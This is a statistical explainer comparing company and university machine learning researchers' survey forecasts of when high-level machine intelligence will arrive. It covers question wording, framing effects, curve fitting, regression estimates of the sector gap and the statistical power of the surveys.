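# When will human-level AI arrive? Company and university researchers' estimates compared

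## What the surveys ask and how a gap between two groups is measured

Researchers have repeatedly surveyed people who publish papers on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, to ask when AI will be able to do everything that human workers can do. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has run most of these surveys, beginning in 2016, and a partly overlapping team ran another in 2019. Most respondents work at universities, and a minority work for companies. The two groups may see the future differently, since a company researcher may know of systems that nobody outside has seen, gain from a belief in rapid progress, or have taken the job because she already held that belief.

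The sector gap is any difference between forecasts from industry and academia. Its size depends partly on what people believe, but also on the wording of the question, the arithmetic that turns a few numbers into a curve, and the rule for assigning people to a sector.

### Two definitions, two very different dates

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to think about what is feasible rather than what firms would adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. This definition is stricter than the one they modelled it on, from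 an earlier survey, which required only that a machine do most professions about as well as a typical person. Under the 2016 wording, HLMI has not arrived if there is even one relevant task that machines cannot do better than human workers, or can do better only at a higher cost.

The 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), used an easier definition than the other surveys. It asked most respondents when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and it left out the condition about cost. An easier target should bring earlier dates, so the 2019 dates are not exactly comparable with those from the other surveys. Comparing sectors within the 2019 survey avoids this problem because respondents in both sectors read the same definition.

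AI Impacts also asked a random subset of respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when, for any occupation, engineers could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. The respondents put it decades later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared the 50% years, the years by which the respondents as a group gave each event an even chance of being feasible.

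| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Different people answered the two questions, but they were assigned at random, so the cause most likely lies in the questions. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2025) states that the cause is unknown and points to two differences in the set-up. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume undisturbed scientific progress. Only the FAOL respondents first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then thought of an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The missing instruction seems a weak explanation, because respondents would have to expect a disaster large enough to set AI back by most of a century. It is more likely that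 they gave late dates because they had just pictured the hardest job to automate that they could think of. People may also understand "task" as something narrow and well specified, and "occupation" as something that involves judgement, responsibility and physical work.

A comparison of company and university researchers needs to ask both groups the same question in the same words. A change of wording that should not matter moves the estimated date by about 70 years or more, much more than a sector gap of five or ten years. Such a gap may still be real, provided that both groups understand the words in the same way.

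### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

The researchers also varied the form of the HLMI question. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, got the fixed-probabilities framing: in how many years will there be a 10% chance of HLMI, a 50% chance, a 90% chance? The other half got the fixed-years framing and gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For most other milestones the last date was 50 years. The mismatch was a slip in an earlier survey, which the team kept for consistency.)

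The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings ask for points on the same curve, so a perfectly consistent person would give matching answers to both, but respondents' answers differ by framing. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. The fixed-years framing also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

Part of the reason may be that people asked about fixed years never have to name the year when the probability reaches 50%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the original 2016 question with some of the people who had answered it three years earlier. Among the 22 who were asked about fixed years, the median probability was 1% for ten years ahead, 4% for twenty and 10% for forty. With answers like these, the 50% year lies far beyond any date in the question and comes entirely from the curve the analyst fits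 to the three points.

Nobody has established which framing gives better forecasts, and the AI Impacts team pools the two. Pooling does not distort a comparison between sectors if each has about the same mix of framings, which random assignment produces in a large sample. But in a group of 50 or 60 company researchers, chance can easily give one framing to noticeably more people than the other, which shifts the company average for a reason unrelated to sector. A careful analysis therefore adjusts for framing.

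### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Take someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 30 years and 90% within 70 years. To get a probability for every other year, the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero today, rises, and levels off at 100%. Two numbers fix it: the scale, *θ*, which stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape, *k*, which governs how the rise is spread out. The probability of arrival within *t* years is

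F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) · ∫ x^(k−1) · e^(−x) dx, with the integral running from 0 to t/θ,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. A computer searches for the shape and scale that bring the curve closest to the three points by least squares, that is, with the smallest sum of squared misses. For this respondent a shape of 2 and a scale of 18 do very well. With *k* = 2 the formula reduces to F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/18) · (1 + t/18), which gives 10.7% at 10 years, 49.6% at 30 years and 90.0% at 70 years.

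Zhang and colleagues point out that the curve always reaches 100% eventually, even though a respondent may believe that HLMI will never come. In 2022 the AI Impacts team entered "never" as the largest number of years that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 as 100 million years. They also discarded impossible answers, such as a probability of arrival that falls over time.

The next step is to combine the individual curves into an aggregate forecast, a single curve for the group. The AI Impacts papers take the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each future year. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median shape and the median scale, and drew one gamma curve from the two. To see the difference, suppose a group of three people whose curves all have a shape of 2, with scales of 6, 18 and 90.

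| | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early respondent | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Middle respondent | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| Late respondent | 48 | 151 | 350 |
| Group, mean of probabilities | 6 | 30 | 220 |
| Group, median parameters | 10 | 30 | 70 |

With mean probabilities, the early respondent makes the group curve start earlier and the late one makes it end later, so the curve is flat and wide. With median parameters, the group curve here is the middle person's. The 50% year is the same either way in this example. In their real data, Zhang and colleagues also found that median parameters gave a steeper curve and that the two methods gave very close 50% years. They preferred median parameters because outliers affect them less and earlier work suggests that they give more accurate forecasts.

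The method for combining answers can shift the 50% year by about as much as a modest gap between sectors. The 2016 answers give a 50% year of 2061 with mean probabilities, and 2058 when Zhang and colleagues reanalyse them with median parameters. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting a distribution to each person's answers and combining those distributions both require judgement. Two sectors' 50% years are comparable only if the analyst used the same methods for both.

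The papers usually draw a 95% confidence interval around an aggregate curve. They calculate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples at random from the actual respondents, allowing repeats, and recomputing the curve each time. The interval measures how precisely the survey estimates the group's average view. It can be narrow even when members of the group disagree widely, as they do in all these surveys. It also widens as the group shrinks, so the curve for company researchers, the smaller group, is usually less certain than the one for university researchers.

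### Putting a number on the gap

Suppose a 2023 survey yields a 50% year of 2063 for company researchers and 2072 for university researchers. The gap is nine years. The waiting times are 40 and 49 years, so university researchers expect to wait about 1.22 times as long. This ratio is easier to compare between surveys, because nine years is a large disagreement among people who expect HLMI within a decade or two and a small one among people who expect it in a century. The ratio has to be calculated from waiting times, counted from the date of the survey, because dividing 2072 by 2063 is meaningless.

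A regression gives the ratio in another form. Regression is a method for estimating how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once, so that the analyst can compare academics with company researchers who had the same question framing and studied in the same part of the world. The outcome here is the natural logarithm of each person's waiting time. Waits run from a few years to many thousands, and the logarithm keeps a handful of enormous answers from swamping the rest. In outline,

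ln(waiting time) = a + b × (1 for an academic, 0 for a company researcher) + terms for the other characteristics.

The coefficient *b* is the difference between the two sectors on the logarithmic scale, so the ratio of academics' expected wait to that of comparable company researchers is e^b, where *e* is about 2.718. If *b* is 0.2, the ratio is 1.22, and academics expect a wait about 22% longer. Where company researchers expect 40 years, comparable academics expect about 49, and where company researchers expect 20, comparable academics expect about 24. If *b* is −0.2, the ratio is 0.82, and academics expect a wait about 18% shorter.

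A coefficient is close to a percentage change only when it is small. Zhang and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.570 for the fixed-probabilities framing and mistakenly describe it as a timeline 57% shorter. Since e^(−0.57) is about 0.57, the wait is 57% *as long*, or 43% shorter. They also describe their outcome as the logarithm of the year, but their intercepts, between about 2.9 and 4.2, fit the logarithm of a waiting time in years. The logarithm of a calendar year such as 2060 is about 7.6.

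Every coefficient comes with a standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved it. The 95% interval runs from roughly two standard errors below the estimate to two above. An estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 gives an interval from 0 to 0.4, so a company wait of 40 years would correspond to an academic wait of between 40 and 60 years.

The measures can give different results even on the same data. The best-documented group difference in these surveys is by region of undergraduate study. In 2016 the aggregate forecast was 30 years for people who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America, a difference of 44 years and a ratio of 2.5. Grace and colleagues ran a regression on the individual answers, in which the coefficient for North America against Asia was 1.05, or a ratio of about 2.9. The regression adjusts for framing, seniority, citations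 and gender, and it averages the logarithms of people's answers instead of comparing two group curves.

### Who counts as industry

The AI Impacts surveys and the 2019 survey sample researchers who have recently published at leading conferences. In 2016 these were the International Conference on Machine Learning and the conference now known as NeurIPS, and by 2023 the list had grown to six publication venues. Company engineers who build AI products but don't publish are not invited. "Industry" in these surveys therefore means company researchers who publish, and they probably have more in common with university researchers than company staff in general do.

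Research assistants used public information to work out where people were employed. For the 2016 survey they used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar. Grace and colleagues' 2025 paper describes the sector labels for a sample from 2023 as best guesses from public data. The labels also overlap. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry. In 2019 the figures were 80% and 35%, which add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents worked in both sectors.

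With a single yes-or-no variable for an academic workplace, a professor who spends two days a week at a company would be counted as an academic. This tends to shrink the measured gap. If the true coefficient between purely academic and purely company researchers were 0.2, and a fifth of the people labelled academic thought like company researchers, the measured coefficient would be about 0.16.

Students are also hard to classify. A third of the 2019 respondents were PhD students, who count as academics even if they have already accepted a company job. A student on a summer internship may be placed in either group, depending on which web page the research assistant finds. The academic group therefore includes people at the start of their careers, some of whom will be in industry a few years later.

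The company group is mixed. Grace and colleagues name OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that aim to build general human-level or transformative AI, and most of the public interest in what "industry" thinks is in the forecasts of people there. But a conference author in industry may just as well work for a chip maker, a bank or a small start-up. If staff at the leading laboratories expected HLMI much sooner than everyone else, a few of them among the other company authors would barely shift the industry average. An industry average close to the academic one would therefore not show what those staff believe.

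## The 2016 survey: a mostly academic sample and no sector comparison

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had papers at the 2015 NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and International Conference on Machine Learning meetings. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) replied. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. The team had the data to compare company and university researchers' forecasts but did not publish a comparison.

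### Who replied, and where they worked

Researchers with strong views about the future of AI may be more willing than others to answer a survey about it. To limit this effect, Grace and colleagues did not mention the topic in the invitation, kept the survey to about 12 minutes and promised confidentiality. They also sent $250 to every tenth participant.

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* lists the question "Where do you work?" on the survey's last page, with three possible answers: industry, academia and other. The team also collected information from people's public profiles. The published shares, 82% in academia and 21% in industry, add up to 103%, so about 3% of respondents must have counted in both groups. The overlap is larger if some people worked in neither. For example, if 5% worked at government laboratories or non-profit organisations, about 8% must have worked in both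 academia and industry.

### A regression without sector

Grace and colleagues regressed waiting times on gender, citations, seniority, question framing and region of undergraduate study. They used a robust regression, which gives outlying answers less weight. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers are theirs. The other two convert each coefficient into a ratio of waiting times, with a 95% interval. The ratios for region are relative to people who studied in Asia, and those for citations and seniority are for one step on a standardised scale.

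| Characteristic | Coefficient | Standard error | Ratio of waiting times | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | −0.25 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.36 to 1.68 |
| Citations (logarithm) | −0.10 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.17 |
| Seniority | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.42 |
| Fixed-probabilities framing | −0.34 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
| Studied in Europe | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.10 to 2.56 |
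| Studied in the Middle East | −0.23 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.38 to 1.65 |
| Studied in North America | 1.05 | 0.21 | 2.86 | 1.90 to 4.30 |
| Studied elsewhere | −0.27 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.24 to 2.40 |

Grace and colleagues did not include whether respondents worked for companies or universities in their regression, so they have no estimate of its effect on forecasts. They state that citations and seniority did not predict forecasts, but do not say this about employers. The 2016 survey therefore provides no evidence on whether company and university researchers agreed.

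Leaving out sector has little effect on the survey's best-known result, the large difference between people who studied in Asia and in North America. If academics expected a wait 22% longer than company researchers do (a coefficient of 0.2), and the share of company researchers differed by 20 percentage points between the two regional groups, the omission would distort the North American coefficient by about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The estimated coefficient is 1.05.

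The distortion could be serious in the other direction. If one sector had 20 percentage points more people who had studied in North America, and correspondingly fewer who had studied in Asia, region alone would create a sector gap of about 0.2 × 1.05 = 0.21. That is a 23% difference in waiting times, even if people who had studied in the same region held identical views in both sectors. This would have made a plain split of the 2016 answers by employer hard to interpret.

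The paper also leaves out sector when it checks for nonresponse bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who were invited but didn't answer. Grace and colleagues collected public information on 406 respondents (they do not explain why this is more than the 352 responses they report) and on a random sample of 399 nonrespondents. The two groups were similar in region of study. Respondents had fewer citations, on average 2,741 against 4,528, and had spent less time in the field, 8.6 years against 11.1. Women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of nonrespondents.

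The paper calls these differences small, which understates the difference in citations, but its regression gives a better reason not to worry. Over- or under-representing a group distorts the average forecast only if that group's forecasts differ from other people's, and forecasts don't seem to vary with citations or seniority. The published tables don't support the same argument for sector, because they show neither whether company researchers replied less often nor whether their forecasts differed.

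### Other publications from the survey

The 2018 journal version of the paper has the same regression and comparison with non-respondents. Its charts split the HLMI forecast by region, the four countries with the most respondents, seniority, citations and question framing, but not by employer. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a longer account of the results on the organisation's website, adds median answers for each question and framing but does not split them by sector either.

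Much of the 2016 survey's data was unpublished at first. In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) described a 344-column spreadsheet and hoped to share the whole dataset soon, minus identifying details. The survey's web page links to the questionnaire but not to a dataset, whereas AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to anonymised data. The 2016 team kept access to the answers, and in 2019 some of its members asked some of the same people the HLMI question again.

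### How precise a comparison would have been

Only some respondents were asked the HLMI question. Of those who answered it, the journal paper's charts cover 211 whose region of study was known, 224 with a known citation count and 200 with known seniority. If 21% of them worked in industry, as in the whole sample, between 42 and 47 company researchers gave a forecast. A sector comparison would probably have had about 45 company researchers and 180 academics.

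The standard error of a difference between two groups is approximately

SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and *s* is the spread of individual answers, here on the logarithmic scale. The regional results reveal *s*. The comparison between 64 people who had studied in North America and 68 who had studied in Asia has a standard error of 0.208, which implies a spread of 1.2, and the 58 who had studied in Europe give the same value. A spread of 1.2 is very wide. Someone one standard deviation above the middle expects to wait e^1.2, or 3.3 times, as long as the person in the middle. The respondents did not realise this, since more than half of them thought that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

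For the two sectors the formula gives

SE = 1.2 × √(1/45 + 1/180) = 0.20,

so the 95% interval would have reached about 0.39 on either side of the estimate. To exclude zero, the estimate would have had to put academics' waiting time at least 48% above that of company researchers or at least 32% below it. Where company researchers expected 40 years, that means 59 years or more for academics, or 27 or fewer.

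The survey would probably have missed a true gap of 22% between company and academic researchers. It would have had about a one-in-six chance of producing a confidence interval that excluded zero, and the same chance of an estimate in the wrong direction, with academics appearing to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people, or about 180 company researchers and 720 academics, all answering the HLMI question.

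A sample of this size could still have detected a very large gap. If academics had expected to wait twice as long as company researchers, it would have shown a statistically clear difference more than nine times in ten. The comparison would have been worth publishing even with 45 people on one side, because it could have ruled out a sector gap about as large as the regional one. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they ignore the few people who belonged to both sectors and the extra uncertainty from adjusting for region.

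### The group differences already known

The expert groups that researchers could compare at the time were divided by field and research community. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll that the two philosophers, both then at Oxford, had carried out in 2012 and 2013. Their definition of HLMI covered only most professions, and the 2016 team later tightened it. One of the four groups they polled was people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a branch of the field that pursues general intelligence directly instead of working on specialised tasks.

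*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports a survey from January and February 2017 that used the same definition. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, suspected that the largest group in the earlier poll, AGI conference-goers, was inclined to expect HLMI early and that other experts would be more cautious. He surveyed authors from two general AI conferences, a group of robotics researchers and, for contrast, readers of a news article about a poker-playing program.

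| Poll | Group | Replies | Median 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AGI conference participants | 72 | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 |
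| Walsh, 2017 | AI conference authors | 200 | 2061 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Robotics researchers | 101 | 2065 |
| Walsh, 2017 | Readers of the news article | 548 | 2039 |

The AGI group's median date is eight to ten years earlier than those of the other three groups in the same poll, and the most cited authors expected to wait about a third longer than the AGI group. The evidence for this gap is weaker than the medians suggest. The mean 50% years are almost identical, 2073 for the AGI group and 2072 for the most cited authors, although a few extremely late answers can dominate a mean. Müller and Bostrom published no confidence intervals, and one of these two groups has only 29 people.

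Response rates also differed sharply. About 65% of the AGI conference participants replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI meetings, so those participants knew who was asking. Some sceptics declined on principle, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, who wrote that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers. All three gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by an earlier year than their group's average, but three answers are too few to settle whether people who didn't reply were more sceptical.

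Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that working on AGI makes people expect it sooner, because someone who thinks general AI is centuries away has little reason to attend a conference about building it. Company researchers may have selected themselves in a similar way, so a gap between company and university researchers would be equally hard to interpret.

Walsh's experts were more cautious than the AGI group, and his two expert groups gave similar dates, 2061 and 2065. The four-year difference means little, because respondents chose from a short list of dates and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between 2050 and 2075. Grace and colleagues compared his results with a date of 2057 from their own survey and concluded that expert opinion about HLMI was much the same outside machine learning. The 2057 date is the median answer to their fixed-probabilities question alone, so it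 matches Walsh's question more closely than their pooled date of 2061 does.

They also call his HLMI question "almost identical" to theirs, which overlooks the difference in definition. Walsh's experts gave slightly later dates for an easier target, so they may have been more cautious than the machine learning authors. The order of his questions may also have made their dates later. His respondents classified 70 occupations by their risk of automation before they gave any date for HLMI, and in the 2016 survey people who first thought about occupations gave much later dates. His non-expert readers went through the same list and still answered 2039, so question order alone cannot explain why the experts' dates were so much later than theirs.

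Neither poll allows a comparison by sector. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for their academic discipline and level of expertise, but not their employer. Walsh asked his respondents eight questions, seven about occupations and one about HLMI.

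## The 2019 survey: a regression estimate of the gap

Zhang and colleagues included workplace in their regression of forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues had not done with the 2016 answers. They estimated that academics expected to wait about 19% longer for HLMI than researchers outside academia, but the data are compatible with anything from a 16% shorter wait to a 69% longer one.

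### The survey and its respondents

Zhang and colleagues invited all 2,652 authors with papers at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning. The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019. A technical error left questions out of some questionnaires, so the team sent out a corrected version, which people completed in March 2020. The team reports 524 replies, a response rate of 20%.

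Two other papers about the same survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) and *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021), report a lower response rate, 17% of 3,030 invitations. Most of the difference comes from including the people whom the team contacted again from the 2016 survey. If the 524 replies include the 84 from those people, then 440 of the newly invited authors replied, which is also 17%.

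Of the 524 people, 296 gave a usable forecast, and 289 of those forecast HLMI. Of the rest, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions, 12 gave probabilities that did not rise over time, and two typed text instead of numbers. The regression excludes the panel from 2016, which answered a question with the stricter 2016 definition.

The 289 respondents answered the question about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The questionnaire took these tasks from O*NET, a database of what workers do in each occupation. The survey randomly assigned 139 people to the fixed-probabilities framing and 150 to the fixed-years framing, which covered 10, 20 and 50 years. Their aggregate forecast gives a 10% chance by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107. The 50% year is two years later than the one Zhang and colleagues calculated from the 2016 answers with the same method, even though the 2019 definition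 was easier to meet. Respondents may have become slightly more cautious, or they may pay little attention to the details of a definition.

### Company researchers replied less often

To check for nonresponse bias, the team collected public information about all respondents and a random sample of 446 people who did not reply. The h-index in the table measures citations. A researcher with an h-index of 14 has 14 papers with at least 14 citations each.

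| | Respondents | Nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|
| Works in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Works in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Is currently a PhD student | 33% | 20% |
| Average h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |

The industry row includes people who also hold a university post, so its almost equal shares do not show that researchers who worked only at companies replied as readily as others. If 524 of 2,652 people replied, the shares imply response rates of about 22% for people with an academic post, 13% for people without one, and 19% for everyone with an industry job. People who worked only outside universities therefore replied least, and a comparison between sectors depends most on them.

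The large number of PhD students among the respondents does not fully explain this. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for PhD enrolment, citations, region and other characteristics in a regression, people in academia were still clearly more likely to have replied. The team nevertheless saw no "concerning levels of response bias", which is reasonable for the overall forecast. If academics expect a wait 19% longer, over-representing them by 12 percentage points lengthens the average wait by only about 2%, or less than a year.

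The estimate of the sector gap is biased if the company researchers who replied hold different views from those who did not. For example, people at companies with strict publicity rules may both decline surveys and know more about unreleased systems. Public information about jobs and citations cannot show whether that happened.

### Curves by workplace

The paper's supplement charts an aggregate forecast for each type of workplace, drawn with median parameters. One curve combines the answers of 223 academics and the other those of 87 people labelled "Industry and other". Zhang and colleagues do not give the 50% year for either curve. The curves are also not adjusted for question framing or region, so even an exact reading of the chart would give only a raw comparison.

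The two groups add up to 310, or 21 more than the 289 people who gave a forecast. If everyone belongs to at least one group, 21 people belong to both, and only 66 have no academic post. The chart counts the 21 people in both groups, while the regression counts them only as academics and so compares 223 people with 66. The 66 may also include people at government laboratories or non-profit organisations. The overlap is proportionally smaller than among all 524 respondents, where at least 15% worked in both sectors, and the paper does not explain why.

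### The sector coefficient

Zhang and colleagues ran three regressions on the logarithm of each person's waiting time. Model 1 includes only gender, years since the undergraduate degree and region of undergraduate study. Model 2 includes citations, workplace, the conference that accepted the person's paper, and familiarity with AI safety research. Model 3 includes all of these variables, plus the question framing and how good or bad the person expects HLMI to be for humanity.

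| | Coefficient for academics | Standard error | Ratio of waiting times | 95% interval | Academics' wait if others expect 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 0.087 | 0.174 | 1.09 | 0.78 to 1.53 | 44 years (31 to 61) |
| Model 3 | 0.176 | 0.177 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.69 | 48 years (34 to 67) |

The ratios and intervals follow from the published coefficients and standard errors. Under Model 3, if researchers outside academia gave a 50% year of 2059, comparable academics would give 2067, with an interval from 2053 to 2086.

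Model 3 is the better basis for an estimate because it adjusts for framing and region, which have much larger coefficients than sector. Its sector coefficient is twice as large as Model 2's, but the increase of 0.089 is only half a standard error. Differences in framing and region between the sectors could explain it. With groups of 223 and 66, the share of people who got the fixed-probabilities framing would typically differ by about 7 percentage points by chance. If academics got that framing more often, Model 2 would understate their wait by about 0.07 × 0.57 = 0.04, or nearly half of the increase. A similar imbalance in region could explain the rest, but the published tables do not break down framing or region by sector.

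Model 3 also adjusts for familiarity with AI safety and expectations about HLMI's impact, both of which a person's job might influence. If working for a company makes people more optimistic about AI, and optimists expect HLMI sooner, then comparing only equally optimistic people would miss part of the effect of employment. In practice this matters little for optimism, because its coefficient is close to zero (−0.028, standard error 0.123). The coefficient for familiarity with AI safety is larger (0.145, standard error 0.107), so adjusting for it could somewhat distort the estimate in either direction.

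The overlap between the two groups probably makes a small difference too. If the 21 academics who also belong to the "Industry and other" group think like company researchers, removing them would raise the coefficient from 0.176 to about 0.19, or from a 19% longer wait to a 21% longer one.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no gap"

The Model 3 coefficient is almost exactly one standard error above zero. If the sectors agreed perfectly, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero, in either direction, about one time in three. The result is not statistically significant, and Zhang and colleagues list only framing as a significant predictor in Model 3. The survey still doesn't show that company and university researchers agree, because it would probably have missed a moderate gap.

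By convention, a study can reliably detect a gap if it has an 80% chance of finding a significant result. This requires a true coefficient about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach the threshold for significance, and another 0.84 for the estimate to fall beyond it four times out of five. The standard error here is 0.177, so the coefficient would have to be 2.8 × 0.177 = 0.496, and e^0.496 is 1.64. Academics would therefore have to expect a wait 64% longer than other researchers do (for example, 66 years instead of 40) or 39% shorter (24 years instead of 40).

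A true gap of 22% would have produced a significant result only about one time in five. Detecting it reliably would require the standard error to fall to about 0.07. That would take roughly six times as many forecasts, or about 1,800, including 400 from people outside academia.

This calculation uses only the standard error. A common alternative is to assume that the true effect equals the estimated one and calculate the chance that the study would have detected it. David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, explains in Development Impact's *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad* that this gives misleading results. He simulated 10,000 experiments that each had an 81% chance of detecting the true effect. Among those that missed it, the alternative method gave an average chance of only 30%. Estimated effects vary a lot from sample to sample, while standard errors vary little,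 so he recommends reporting the smallest detectable effect instead.

If the model is sound, someone who had no prior view on which sector expects HLMI sooner should now put about 84% probability on academics expecting the longer wait. The survey also gives good evidence that publishing company researchers, as a group, did not expect HLMI in half the time that academics did. If academics truly expected to wait twice as long as other researchers, an estimate as low as 0.176 would be nearly three standard errors too small.

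These forecasts predate GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, so they cannot reflect any advantage that company researchers have since gained from working with such models.

### Larger differences by region and framing

Zhang and colleagues found larger coefficients for region of study and question framing than for sector. In the main text, they misread the regional and framing coefficients as percentages. The table gives the Model 3 coefficients, the percentages this misreading produces, and the correct percentages.

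| Characteristic | Coefficient | Standard error | Read as a percentage | Correct change in wait | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities framing, against fixed years | −0.570 | 0.195 | 57% shorter | 43% shorter | 0.39 to 0.83 |
| Studied in Asia, against North America | −0.495 | 0.230 | 49% shorter | 39% shorter | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Academic workplace | 0.176 | 0.177 | 18% longer | 19% longer | 0.84 to 1.69 |

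Reading a coefficient directly as a percentage change would hardly matter for sector, but for framing it turns a 40-year wait into 17 years instead of the correct 23. A coefficient of −1.1 would be read as a wait 110% shorter, which is impossible, when the correct figure is 67%.

The 49% for Asia contains a second slip. The main text attributes it to the regression with only demographic characteristics (Model 1), but it matches the coefficient in Model 3. The Model 1 coefficient is −0.472, which means a wait 38% shorter. The slip does not affect the conclusion, because the two coefficients convert to almost the same percentage.

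The interval for the sector gap extends to 1.69, so it includes a difference as large as the regional one. People who had studied in North America expected to wait 1.64 times as long as those who had studied in Asia. The estimated sector difference is smaller, but the survey doesn't establish that sector matters less than region.

The estimated regional difference also changed between surveys. The 2019 coefficient, with the sign reversed, is less than half the 1.05 that Grace and colleagues found for North America against Asia in 2016. The change of about 0.56 has a standard error of about 0.31, so chance could explain it, and the two surveys also defined HLMI differently. If the estimate of the best-documented group difference can shrink this much in three years, a single estimate of a smaller difference deserves little confidence.

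### The warning about multiple comparisons

Zhang and colleagues ask researchers who cite these results to mention that none of the significant ones would remain significant after a Holm correction, which limits the risk of false positives when an analyst tests many characteristics at once. Model 3 has 16 coefficients besides the intercept. If none of the 16 characteristics had any effect, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level.

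A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed. The Holm correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 5% divided by the number of tests, the next below 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on. Once one fails, all the larger ones fail too. With 16 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.003. The smallest is the one for framing, at just under 0.004, so it narrowly fails, and so do all the others, including the one for Asia, which is about 0.03.

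The team suggests two explanations. Researchers' dates may not depend much on any of these characteristics, or the regression may have too many terms for a sample of 289 people.

This warning is not a good reason to dismiss the framing effect, because the team assigned framings at random and the fixed-years framing had already produced later dates in 2016. A hypothesis that comes from earlier data needs less correction for multiple comparisons than one found by searching through 16 coefficients. The regional difference had also appeared in 2016, but region is not random and the 2019 evidence for it is weaker. The 2016 survey gave no estimate for sector, and the 2019 sector coefficient was not significant even before correction.

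### Other answers that bear on the gap

If company researchers expect HLMI sooner because they have seen unreleased systems, they should also give earlier dates for near-term achievements. The 2019 survey asked each person about three of these milestones, such as an AI system writing a bestselling novel or folding laundry as well as a shop assistant. Each milestone received an average of about 37 forecasts. If respondents had the same mix of workplaces as in the HLMI question, only about eight of those forecasts would come from people outside academia, far too few for a comparison.

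Zhang and colleagues also found that people who expected HLMI later did not expect the milestones noticeably later. In one of their regressions, on logarithmic scales, the coefficient was 0.067 (standard error 0.165). By that estimate, someone who expected to wait twice as long for HLMI would expect to wait only about 5% longer for a milestone. Learning early what the next systems can do might not change a person's HLMI date much, but the standard error is too large to rule out a moderate link.

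In their 2021 paper on governance, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and industry in views on how openly researchers should share methods, code, data and trained models. Each person answered for only three of the seven listed aspects of research, so this comparison too could miss a moderate difference.

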